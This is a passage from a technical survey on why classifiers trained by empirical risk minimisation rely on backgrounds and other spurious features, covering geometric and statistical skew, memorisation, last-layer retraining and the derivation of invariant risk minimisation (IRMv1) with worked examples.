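Bersch and colleagues also looked inside five vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches, and studied one most closely. In some of its errors, many patches individually indicated the right object but the final answer was still wrong. The right class was in the top five for 98.7% of these errors. A rule that compared the top two candidates raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to tune it. The other four models also made errors of this kind, and the same rule raised their accuracy too. In most of the main model's additional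 errors at large distances, however, few patches showed any sign of the object.

Other researchers generate the whole picture. Spawrious is a set of synthetic photographs of four dog breeds in six settings, where the settings that go with each breed change between training and testing. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, trained ResNet-50 on it by ERM. Average accuracy was 91.0% and worst-group accuracy 84.1% in an easy version, compared with 77.4% and 54.9% in a hard version, where more settings change at once. This is weaker evidence about backgrounds than a cut-out experiment, because the generator draws a new dog for each picture and may draw some breeds less distinctly in some settings.

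### Multimodal models

Backgrounds still affect image classifiers. Bersch and colleagues measured drops of 9 to 19 points, no smaller than the gaps of 6 to 14 points that ImageNet-trained networks showed on ImageNet-9. The two results are not directly comparable, because one test has 1,000 classes and the other nine. For multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, the evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk in some tasks and moved to others, where models overlook small objects in odd places, for example. Few experiments on these models change only the background.

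Waterbirds is one of the few direct tests. Roder and Schweighofer ran three models on it without training them on the dataset. Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model that they told to ignore the background, averaged 86.5% accuracy, with 70.6% in the worst group. CLIP reached 60.0% and 31.5%, and SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in a text, reached 64.1% and 38.0%. Calling every bird in the standard test set a landbird would be right 78% of the time, so CLIP and SAM 3 may have trouble with the categories themselves as well as the backgrounds. Qwen3-VL's lower accuracy in its worst group could also be due to backgrounds, pasted edges, wrong labels or a mixture of these.

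Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, kept the photographs the same and changed the questions. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" with the same question about a vehicle, which was also in the picture. For some other pictures, they asked about an absent object that the scene made likely. They scored the answers by macro F1, which reflects both missed objects and false reports. GPT-5 scored 100 on 50 ordinary questions and 61 on the 50 replacements, where guessing gives about 50. On the full test of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and a small version of Qwen3-VL scored 79.6.

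Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the drop because the images are identical, but the objects are different, and a distant vehicle may be harder to see than a bat. In the full test, they also chose the objects they asked about from those that take up less of the picture. GPT-5 made many mistakes about unexpected objects, but the results don't show how many of these the setting caused. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may do better.

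In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) sorted real photographs by whether they contained a usual companion of the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2024, recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the companion present and 67.6% without it. It was also 26 times as likely to report an absent object when the companion was present. These gaps overstate the typical effect, because the researchers tried up to 32 companions for each object and kept the one with the largest effect. As with CounterAnimal's polar bears, the photographs with and without the companion may also differ in other ways.

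In a further experiment that comes closer to an intervention, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the parts of the model's input that corresponded to the object and left the surroundings in place. The models' output still often indicated that the object was present. Adding a warning about the misleading feature to the prompt made no meaningful difference, and the image encoder showed the same bias on its own. The dependence on surroundings therefore seems to be present before the model processes the question, which suggests that it comes from how these systems are trained.

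## Why minimising training error favours the background

A classifier trained with ERM may use the background for several reasons. Sometimes the background provides information about the label that the animal's shape does not. In other cases, a classifier that used only the shape would have zero training error, but so would many others, and the training algorithm may find one that uses the background. A flexible enough model can also rely on the background for most pictures and memorise the rest. These causes can act together, but they need different remedies.

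### Noisy shapes

In the two-country example, the background rule won because the shape rule was right only 75% of the time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a similar case with measurements in place of yes-or-no clues. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. The shape measurement $x_s$ varies around $y$ with variance $\sigma_s^2$ in every environment. The background measurement $x_b$ varies around $y$ with variance $\sigma_b^2$, but only in the training data. If both follow normal distributions and err independently, and the two animals are equally common, the most accurate classifier on the training distribution predicts the sign of

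$$\frac{x_s}{\sigma_s^2} + \frac{x_b}{\sigma_b^2}$$

The classifier that minimises training error weights each clue in proportion to its precision, so it gives the background some weight whenever the shape is noisy. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for shape and 2 for background. A classifier that uses only shape is right 84.1% of the time, and one that uses both clues is right 86.8% of the time. In a new country where the background varies around $-y$ instead of $y$, the combined classifier's accuracy drops to 74.9%, while the shape-only classifier's stays at 84.1%.

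More pictures from the same countries would not help, because the combined classifier is the best one for those countries. Arjovsky and colleagues' linear regression example also depends on noise of this kind. The effect appeared weakly in ImageNet-9, where networks trained on random backgrounds did somewhat worse on unaltered photographs.

Noise can't explain why networks use the background when shape alone identifies the animal. Shape seems nearly sufficient in most photographs of cows, since a person can usually name the animal whatever is behind it.

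### Four pictures and no reason to fail

Nagarajan and colleagues studied this puzzle by defining tasks that should be easy. The shape determines the label without error, and the distribution of shapes is the same in every environment. Given the label, the background is independent of the shape. The background takes only two values in training, and the classifier receives shape and background as separate inputs. Each condition rules out a known reason for failure, so if the classifier still relies on the background, that needs another explanation.

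In the simplest such task, the shape feature $x_s$ equals $y$, and the background feature $x_b$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. A linear classifier computes the score $w_s x_s + w_b x_b$ and predicts "cow" if it is positive. The margin of an example is its score multiplied by $y$, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose weight vector has the smallest length (norm) $\lVert w \rVert$ while giving every training example a margin of at least 1.

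People usually train models by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. For two classes, the usual loss is the logistic or cross-entropy loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for an example with margin $m$. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on this loss gradually approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier.

In the simple task, animals on their usual background require $w_s + w_b \ge 1$, and those on the other background require $w_s - w_b \ge 1$. The smallest solution is $w_s = 1$ and $w_b = 0$, which ignores the background. This is still the solution even if 999 cows in 1,000 stand on grass, because the constraints don't depend on the number of examples of each kind. The four combinations of animal and scenery are therefore not enough to reproduce the failure.

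### Geometric skew

Some real shapes are harder to recognise than others, and a large group of pictures will probably include more of the hard ones than a small group. Suppose the few animals on unusual backgrounds all have clear outlines, while some of the many on usual backgrounds are half hidden. The table gives one picture of each kind, with the background coded as $+2$ for grass and $-2$ for sand.

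| Picture | Shape | Background | Score from shape alone | Maximum-margin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden cow on grass | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Clear cow on sand | 4 | −2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Half-hidden camel on sand | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Clear camel on grass | −4 | 2 | −4 | −1.0 |
| New picture: half-hidden cow on sand | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 |

Shape alone classifies all four training pictures correctly, but it needs a weight of 1 to give the half-hidden animals a margin of 1. The weights $w_s = 0.4$ and $w_b = 0.3$ also give every picture a margin of 1, but their norm is only 0.5, and they define the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier uses the background to help classify the half-hidden animals, and the clear outlines of the other two outweigh their misleading backgrounds, but it misclassifies the new cow as a camel.

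Nagarajan and colleagues call the underlying imbalance a geometric skew. To measure it, they compare two classifiers that use only the shape. One has the smallest weights, $w_{all}$, that give all the training examples a margin of 1. The other has the smallest weights, $w_{min}$, that do so for the minority, meaning the examples where background and label disagree. With $r = \lVert w_{min}\rVert / \lVert w_{all}\rVert$, and leaving out small correction terms, the background's contribution $c$ to the score of the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

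$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, $r$ is 1 and $c$ is at most zero. If the minority is very easy to fit, $r$ is near zero and $c$ is at least about 1. Changing the background then lowers a margin of 1 by about 2, which reverses the answer. For values of $r$ between these extremes, the limits on $c$ are loose. In the table $r$ is 0.25, so $c$ could be anywhere from 0 to 3, and it is actually 0.6.

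The argument depends on a model needing larger weights to fit a larger dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but did not prove that it must happen. They suspect it happens because larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

They also produced the failure in non-image data. They trained a linear classifier on a dataset of people's habits and measurements to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. In the original data, whether someone mainly used public transport had almost no relation to the label, and the maximum-margin classifier gave it almost no weight (0.008 of the norm) and made no test errors. They then selected a training set in which transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10, and the weight rose to 0.12 of the norm. Accuracy was 99.5% on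 test cases where transport and label agreed and 57.2% where they disagreed, although the other features were still enough to classify everyone correctly.

A skew can arise even when colour and label are uncorrelated. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green at random. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were green. When every test picture was green, a network's accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more. Their explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels carries a second copy of the picture, which helps to classify blue pictures but has its sign reversed in green ones. Accuracy fell less when a tenth of the training pictures were green.

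### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can also leave a classifier relying on the background when the maximum-margin classifier would not. In the simple task, shape equals $y$ and background equals $+1$ or $-1$. Let $p$ be the share of training pictures where background and label agree. At first every picture has the same loss, so the first step moves the weights along the average of $y x$, which is 1 for shape and $2p-1$ for background. At $p = 0.9$, the background's weight after that step is 80% of the shape's.

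Nagarajan and colleagues analyse what happens next using the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss. For this task the equations have an exact solution. If the weights start at zero and training proceeds in tiny steps for a time $t$, then

$$w_b(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}, \qquad w_s(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\Big[(1+2pt)\,(1+2(1-p)t)\Big]$$

With $p = 0.9$, this gives:

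| Training time $t$ | Shape weight | Background weight | Ratio of background to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | near 0 | near 0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background's weight levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9$, or about 1.10, and never falls. The ratio of its weight to the shape's shrinks only because the shape's weight keeps growing logarithmically with training time $t$. Reaching a ratio of 0.01 would take a training time of about $10^{48}$. Long before then, the model would have classified every training picture correctly, leaving almost no loss to drive further change. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that, in their easy tasks without geometric skew, the ratio falls no faster than in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and more slowly when the background agrees with the label more often.

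This statistical skew is mild enough that the classifier correctly labels all four combinations of animal and background in the simple task throughout training. It fails only if a new picture has a much weaker shape or a much stronger background than the training pictures. For example, after a training time of 1,000, it mislabels a cow on sand if the shape feature is below 0.17.

To isolate the effect in neural networks, the researchers made two versions of each of 30,000 handwritten digits, one with a background that agreed with its label and one with a background that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact copies add no harder shapes, so the geometry did not change. A network trained on the enlarged set was still more vulnerable to changes in the background than one trained on the balanced set. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10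 gave the same result, but even the network trained on balanced data was not fully robust, which points to causes that linear theory misses.

Copying the minority pictures until the groups are equal in size would remove a statistical skew but not a geometric one, because a copied picture is no harder to classify than the original.

### Simple features first

Another explanation is simplicity bias: networks tend to use features that are simple to learn and neglect complex ones that predict the label equally well or better. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) revisits an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) showed an extreme form of this bias. Each picture has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder image, such as a car or a truck, in its bottom half. When both halves predicted the label perfectly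 in training, networks relied only on the digit. On test pictures where the halves disagreed, worst-group accuracy was 0%.

In photographs, the background may be the simpler feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and followed its output for landbirds on land. They showed the network the birds and the backgrounds separately as training went on, and its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner. They also prove, for an idealised model of a wide network, that a spurious feature dominates early training if

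$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and invariant features, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The factor $2\alpha - 1$ is the same one that appeared in the first step of the simple task. With 95% agreement, the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird, but with 60% agreement it must be five times as strong. The theorem covers only the early part of training, and its "strength" is an abstract quantity that nobody has measured for forests or gulls.

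Another result from Kirichenko and colleagues casts doubt on whether backgrounds are always the easier feature. They reversed the Waterbirds task by training a network to classify the background, with the bird as the misleading clue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, close to the 73.8% for the usual task. When bird and background agreed in every training picture, accuracy was 36.1% for the reversed task and 38.4% for the usual one. The networks relied on the spurious clue to about the same extent in both tasks. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made birds unusually easy for them to recognise.

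### Large margins and memorised noise

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also trace the problem to maximum margins, but in their account the classifier handles the exceptions by fitting noise. They simulated examples with 300 input numbers. One always equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$. Another, the shortcut, is ten times the label in 90% of the examples and minus ten times the label in the rest. The other 298 are random noise.

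A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly. The researchers then tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut and label agreed and about 30% of the time where they disagreed. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not fix this, though the training loss fell to around $10^{-9}$.

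The explanation is again the size of the weights. The perfect feature needs a weight of 1 to produce a margin of 1, but the shortcut needs only 0.1 because its values are ten times as large. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on about 100 training examples, so the model has to fit these exceptions another way. It can multiply each one's noise by its label, add up the results, and use a small multiple of the sum as its weights on the noise. Each exception's own noise then moves its output about 298 units towards its label, while any other example's noise typically moves it only about 17 units in a random direction. This doesn't help with new exceptions, because their noise is different.

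Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when there are few exceptions, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. The result depends heavily on the last condition. They scaled the shortcut by a factor of ten to imitate the observation that networks tend to learn shortcuts first, so the theorem assumes a prominent shortcut and does not explain why backgrounds would be prominent.

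If the preference for large margins causes shortcut learning, a different loss should help. A rule that uses only a perfect feature gives every example the same margin, and Puli and colleagues prove that no other linear classifier does so in their simulated task with fewer inputs than examples. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold. They report that these losses reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks without shortcut labels. The losses are less suited to data in which shape predicts the label imperfectly, because a shape rule would then get some training examples wrong and could not give them all the same margin.

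### Memorising the exceptions

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) quotes a more general hypothesis from his book *The Invariance Principle*, that models that minimise training error "quickly learn a simplistic pattern that addresses the majority of training examples" and memorise the minority that contradict it. In his version of the cow-and-camel story, the training data include a few cows on beaches and camels on grass. The model memorises their labels, so it makes no training errors but misclassifies every new cow on a beach.

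The model in Puli and colleagues' simulation behaves much like this. So, in part, does Sagawa and colleagues' longest-trained network on Waterbirds, which seems to have memorised some of its few waterbirds on land. Many researchers, including Sagawa and colleagues, consider overparameterisation one of the causes of shortcut learning. An overparameterised model has more adjustable weights than training examples, so it can easily memorise them. But overparameterisation isn't strictly necessary, since Puli and colleagues' model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Memorisation is also a problem for IRM, because the penalty in its practical version, IRMv1, is zero once the training loss is zero.

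If the hypothesis were literally true, networks would have almost 0% accuracy on new pictures that contradict the simple pattern, but real networks do considerably better. Sagawa and colleagues' network got 60% of its worst group right, which is poor, but a network that used only the scenery would get nearly all of those pictures wrong. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, even a network that had seen no exceptions in training got 38.4% of its worst group right, so both networks must have learned something about the birds.

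### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how much by showing their Waterbirds networks the same test birds on plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Bird and background agree in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Bird and background agree in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
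| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the scenery removed, all four networks recognised birds about equally well. The network's output for a whole picture was also roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, as if the two were separate pieces of evidence. However, the network in the last row also reached only 75.2% when backgrounds were present, even though it had never seen a natural background in this training and so could not have learned to associate birds with scenery there. Cluttered or unfamiliar scenery can evidently cause many errors without any spurious correlation.

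A classifier of this kind consists of a representation Φ, which turns the picture into a list of features, and a last layer $w$, which weights those features to produce an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the whole network by ERM, then kept Φ and replaced $w$ with a new last layer, which they fitted by logistic regression on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group. They call this deep feature reweighting.

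The table compares it with ERM and with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives extra weight throughout training to the groups with the highest loss. Besides Waterbirds, the tests are CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of a religion or other group can be misleading.

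| Dataset | ERM, worst group | New last layer, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | New last layer, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining one layer raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points and roughly matched a method that requires group labels for the entire training set. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the ERM models had clearly learned most of the features they needed but gave them too little weight.

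Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the failure to the representation, and IRM searches for a new one that leaves out the spurious features. But if the ordinary representation already contains the animal's shape, finding better weights for the existing features may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues also mention later work in which features learned by ERM were highly competitive with those learned by group DRO.

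The new layer has to learn from held-out pictures, since reusing the training pictures worked significantly worse. This may be because the network has already memorised the few training pictures of waterbirds on land, so their features no longer show how it would respond to new ones.

However, the network does not always learn the shape. In the two-part pictures with a perfect correlation, a new last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks. It could tell coats from dresses, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained only on the digits did about as well on that task (92.1%) after they retrained its last layer. Success with a new last layer therefore doesn't prove that ERM learned the relevant feature from the training data, because generic features may be enough. The Waterbirds networks also began with generic features, learned from ImageNet, although the researchers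 report similar results on other data without pretraining.

Reliance on texture was harder to correct than reliance on scenery. When shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on them raised it to 81.4%, so some biases are evidently built into the representation.

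The method also needs examples of every group, with the groups labelled. Kirichenko and colleagues point to a later method that reduces the labelling by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss, but the data must still include the exceptions. A developer with no pictures of cows on sand cannot balance the last layer's training set, even if the network has learned what a cow looks like.

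## The invariance principle and how IRM computes it

Balancing the last layer's training set requires labelling the background of every held-out picture, whereas IRM needs only a record of which environment each example came from. Nobody has to identify the spurious feature in advance, as long as its relation to the label differs between the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues took this idea from statisticians who had used stable relationships to look for causes.

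### Testing subsets of variables

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) tried to identify which of several measured variables directly cause a target $Y$. They used the fact that the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. If a cause is left out, or an effect of $Y$ is included, the distribution often does change.

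Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the variables. It accepts a subset if the data are consistent with the same regression weights and the same noise distribution in every environment, and it reports the variables that appear in all the accepted subsets. The true set of causes is one of the subsets tested, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. When the true set is accepted, it contains every reported variable, so the probability that all the reported variables are real causes is at least 95%. The method may miss causes. With only one environment, for example, the empty subset passes, so the method reports nothing.

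Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more when other genes were knocked out than when none were, so the empty subset failed. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing that gene passed.

The 95% guarantee assumes that nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself and that the noise in $Y$ has the same distribution everywhere. The main worked example in the 2019 IRM paper, Example 1, violates the second assumption. It has one cause of $Y$ and one effect:

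$$X_1 \sim N(0, s), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

Here $N(0,s)$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance $s$, where $s$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. $X_2$ tracks $Y$ to within about one unit unless someone intervenes on $X_2$. The table shows the best linear predictor of $Y$ from each subset of inputs.

| Inputs | Best weights, $s=10$ | Best weights, $s=20$ | Mean squared error, $s=10$ | Mean squared error, $s=20$ |
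|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

In general, the weight is $s/(s+\tfrac12)$ for $X_2$ alone, and the weights are $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(s+1)$ when both inputs are available. (The 2019 paper prints these formulas with standard deviations where the variances belong; Lopez-Paz gives them correctly.)

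Only the regression on $X_1$ keeps the same weight in both environments, but its error doubles from one to the other, so a test for equal noise rejects it. The faster of the two tests that Peters and colleagues propose fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of its errors across environments. The variances differ by only about 2% for $X_2$ alone and 4% for both inputs. With 1,000 examples from each environment, the test would usually miss differences this small, accept both subsets and identify $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, as its cause. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore call the method unsuited to this example.

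Searching through subsets of variables is impractical for photographs because the number of subsets doubles with every added variable. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, and a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 variables. Faster computers would not solve the problem, because a cow can stand anywhere in the frame and no fixed set of pixels contains its outline. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the things a camera captures, not between pixels. The useful variables therefore have to be built from the pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes IRM as replacing the selection of subsets with a search over a continuous space of transformations.

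### The constrained problem

That transformation is the representation Φ. The IRM principle is to find a Φ for which the same classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment. In his book, Lopez-Paz states the principle as "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations."

Suppose that developers in countries A and B receive the same Φ, and each fits the best possible last layer $w$ to local photographs. If Φ outputs only the background colour, the developer in A will assign a green background an 80% probability of being a cow photograph, and the developer in B will assign it 90%. If Φ outputs only the shape rule's prediction, both will assign that prediction a 75% probability of being correct, so the same $w$ is optimal in both countries.

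Many representations pass this test, including useless ones, so IRM selects the predictor with the lowest total training error among those that pass:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w\circ\Phi) = \min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \;\text{ in each training environment } e$$

The expression $w\circ\Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar w$ on the same representation has a lower risk in any training environment.

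For squared error and cross-entropy, the best prediction is the expected label given the features. The constraint is then equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. In Example 1, the expected value of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments. Given $X_2$, it is $0.952X_2$ in one and $0.976X_2$ in the other. Only the expected value has to match, so the doubling of the noise does no harm. Some related methods require the whole distribution of the label given the features to match, as *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) notes.

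The condition applies only to feature values that occur in both environments, so it holds automatically if the environments have none in common. If a model's representation retains the marks by which Zech and colleagues' network recognised the hospital, for example, the model could use a different rule for each hospital and the representation would still qualify as invariant. Restricting $w$ to linear functions, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, does not prevent this if Φ is flexible enough to tell the hospitals apart by itself.

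### When invariance picks out the causes

Arjovsky and colleagues connect invariance to causation through structural equation models. These models have one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from noise and its direct causes, called its parents. Example 1 is such a model, and the only parent of $Y$ is $X_1$. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for instance by fixing $X_2$ at 0, and every intervention creates an environment.

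*Invariant Risk Minimization* counts an intervention as valid if it creates no causal loops, leaves the expected value of $Y$ given its parents unchanged, and keeps the variance of $Y$ given its parents within a finite range. It then states that, across all environments produced by valid interventions, a predictor is invariant if and only if it is the expected value of $Y$ given its parents. This predictor also has the lowest out-of-distribution risk. In Example 1 it is the rule $\hat Y = X_1$. Any other linear rule gives some weight to $X_2$ or the wrong weight to $X_1$, and an intervention on that variable can make the rule's error arbitrarily large.

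This result is about all possible environments, but a developer has only a few. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues point out that other predictors can be invariant across a finite set of environments, so a predictor that is invariant across the training environments may still rely on something other than causes.

The result also requires that $Y$ depend on its parents in the same way in every environment. If annotators in one country count water buffalo as cows and annotators in another do not, even the animal's outline relates to the label differently in the two countries.

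It is also not obvious that the causes of a label are in the picture, a question the two fictional students in the 2019 paper discuss. When the label is the result of a tumour biopsy and the input is an X-ray, the tumour affects the picture, and the relation between label and picture may vary between hospitals. When an annotator labels a photograph by looking at it, the photograph causes the label. If annotators are careful and follow the same rules everywhere, the expected label given the whole photograph is the same in every environment. The unaltered photograph then satisfies the IRM constraint, so the constraint gives no reason to discard the pasture.

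A relationship can also be invariant when it is hard to say what causes what. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature in the same way under many conditions, although none of the three is obviously the cause of the others.

### From the constraint to a penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. Every time training changes Φ, someone would have to find the best classifier again in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty:

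$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\, D(w,\Phi,e) \Big]$$

$D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of $D$ relative to training error.

An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for the environment. With squared error and a linear $w$, there is a formula for that classifier:

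$$w^e = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)^\top\Phi(X^e)\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)^\top Y^e\big]$$

Suppose Φ outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$ in Example 1, where $c$ controls how much of the gauge Φ keeps, and $w = (1, 0)$, which uses only $X_1$. The invariant representation has $c = 0$, so a good penalty should fall steadily as $c$ approaches 0. The table gives this distance and a replacement for it at $s = 10$.

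| $c$ | Distance between classifiers | Normal-equation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier compensates with a larger and larger weight on the second feature. The distance grows without limit and then drops to zero at exactly $c=0$. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the invariant representation. (Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance approaches zero for very large $c$. According to the formula it levels off at about 0.83, but the slope still has the wrong direction.)

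The trouble comes from the inverse matrix in the formula for $w^e$. Multiplying both sides by the matrix removes the inverse and leaves the normal equations, which an optimal $w$ must satisfy. The replacement penalty measures how badly $w$ violates them:

$$D_{lin}(w,\Phi,e) = \Big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)^\top\Phi(X^e)\big]\,w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)^\top Y^e\big] \Big\rVert^2$$

In the example this equals $c^2s^2$, which falls smoothly to zero.

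Training could still shrink this penalty just by rescaling Φ and $w$. For example, dividing the output of Φ by 100 and multiplying $w$ by 100 leaves every prediction the same but makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues keep $w$ fixed and train only Φ. This doesn't limit which predictors the model can learn, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to $w$.

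They also show that, for linear predictors and convex losses, the fixed $w$ can be a single number. Let $v$ be the vector of weights that a linear predictor gives to the inputs. It consists of some representation followed by a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the predictions are scaled by a common factor. A linear predictor is therefore invariant exactly when scaling all its predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment. This means Φ can output the prediction itself, with $w$ fixed at 1.0.

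With squared error, the normal-equation penalty at $w = 1.0$ is a quarter of the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. The derivative also exists for cross-entropy and other differentiable losses, so Arjovsky and colleagues use it for all of them. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

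Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back ERM.

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, $w$ scales its confidence. On the pooled pictures from countries A and B, the best background rule is 85% confident that an animal on grass is a cow. It is overconfident in A, where it is right 80% of the time, and underconfident in B, where it is right 90% of the time. The derivative of its loss with respect to $w$ is therefore $+0.087$ in A and $-0.087$ in B. A shape rule with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in both countries. The background rule has the lower loss, but when $\lambda$ is above about 19, its penalty outweighs that advantage.

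A derivative of zero is a weaker condition than the original constraint because it rules out improvements by scaling but not by other changes, such as adding a constant. For example, a predictor that always outputs zero has no penalty, even where the average label differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the error term to eliminate such predictors, but leave open whether there are non-invariant predictors that neither term would rule out.

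### IRMv1 on Example 1

If both environments supply the same number of examples, regression on the pooled data gives the same weights as regression on a single environment with $s = 15$. ERM therefore puts a weight of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$. Its mean squared error is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second. The derivatives with respect to $w$ are about $+0.59$ and $-0.59$, which cancel when the data are pooled. The penalty depends only on small mismatches in the scale of the predictions. The first environment's error would be lowest if all the predictions were 1.5% smaller, and the second's if they were 0.8% larger.

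To find the predictors with no penalty, write a linear rule as $aX_1 + bX_2$. Half the derivative of its risk is

$$s\,\big(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\big) + b^2$$

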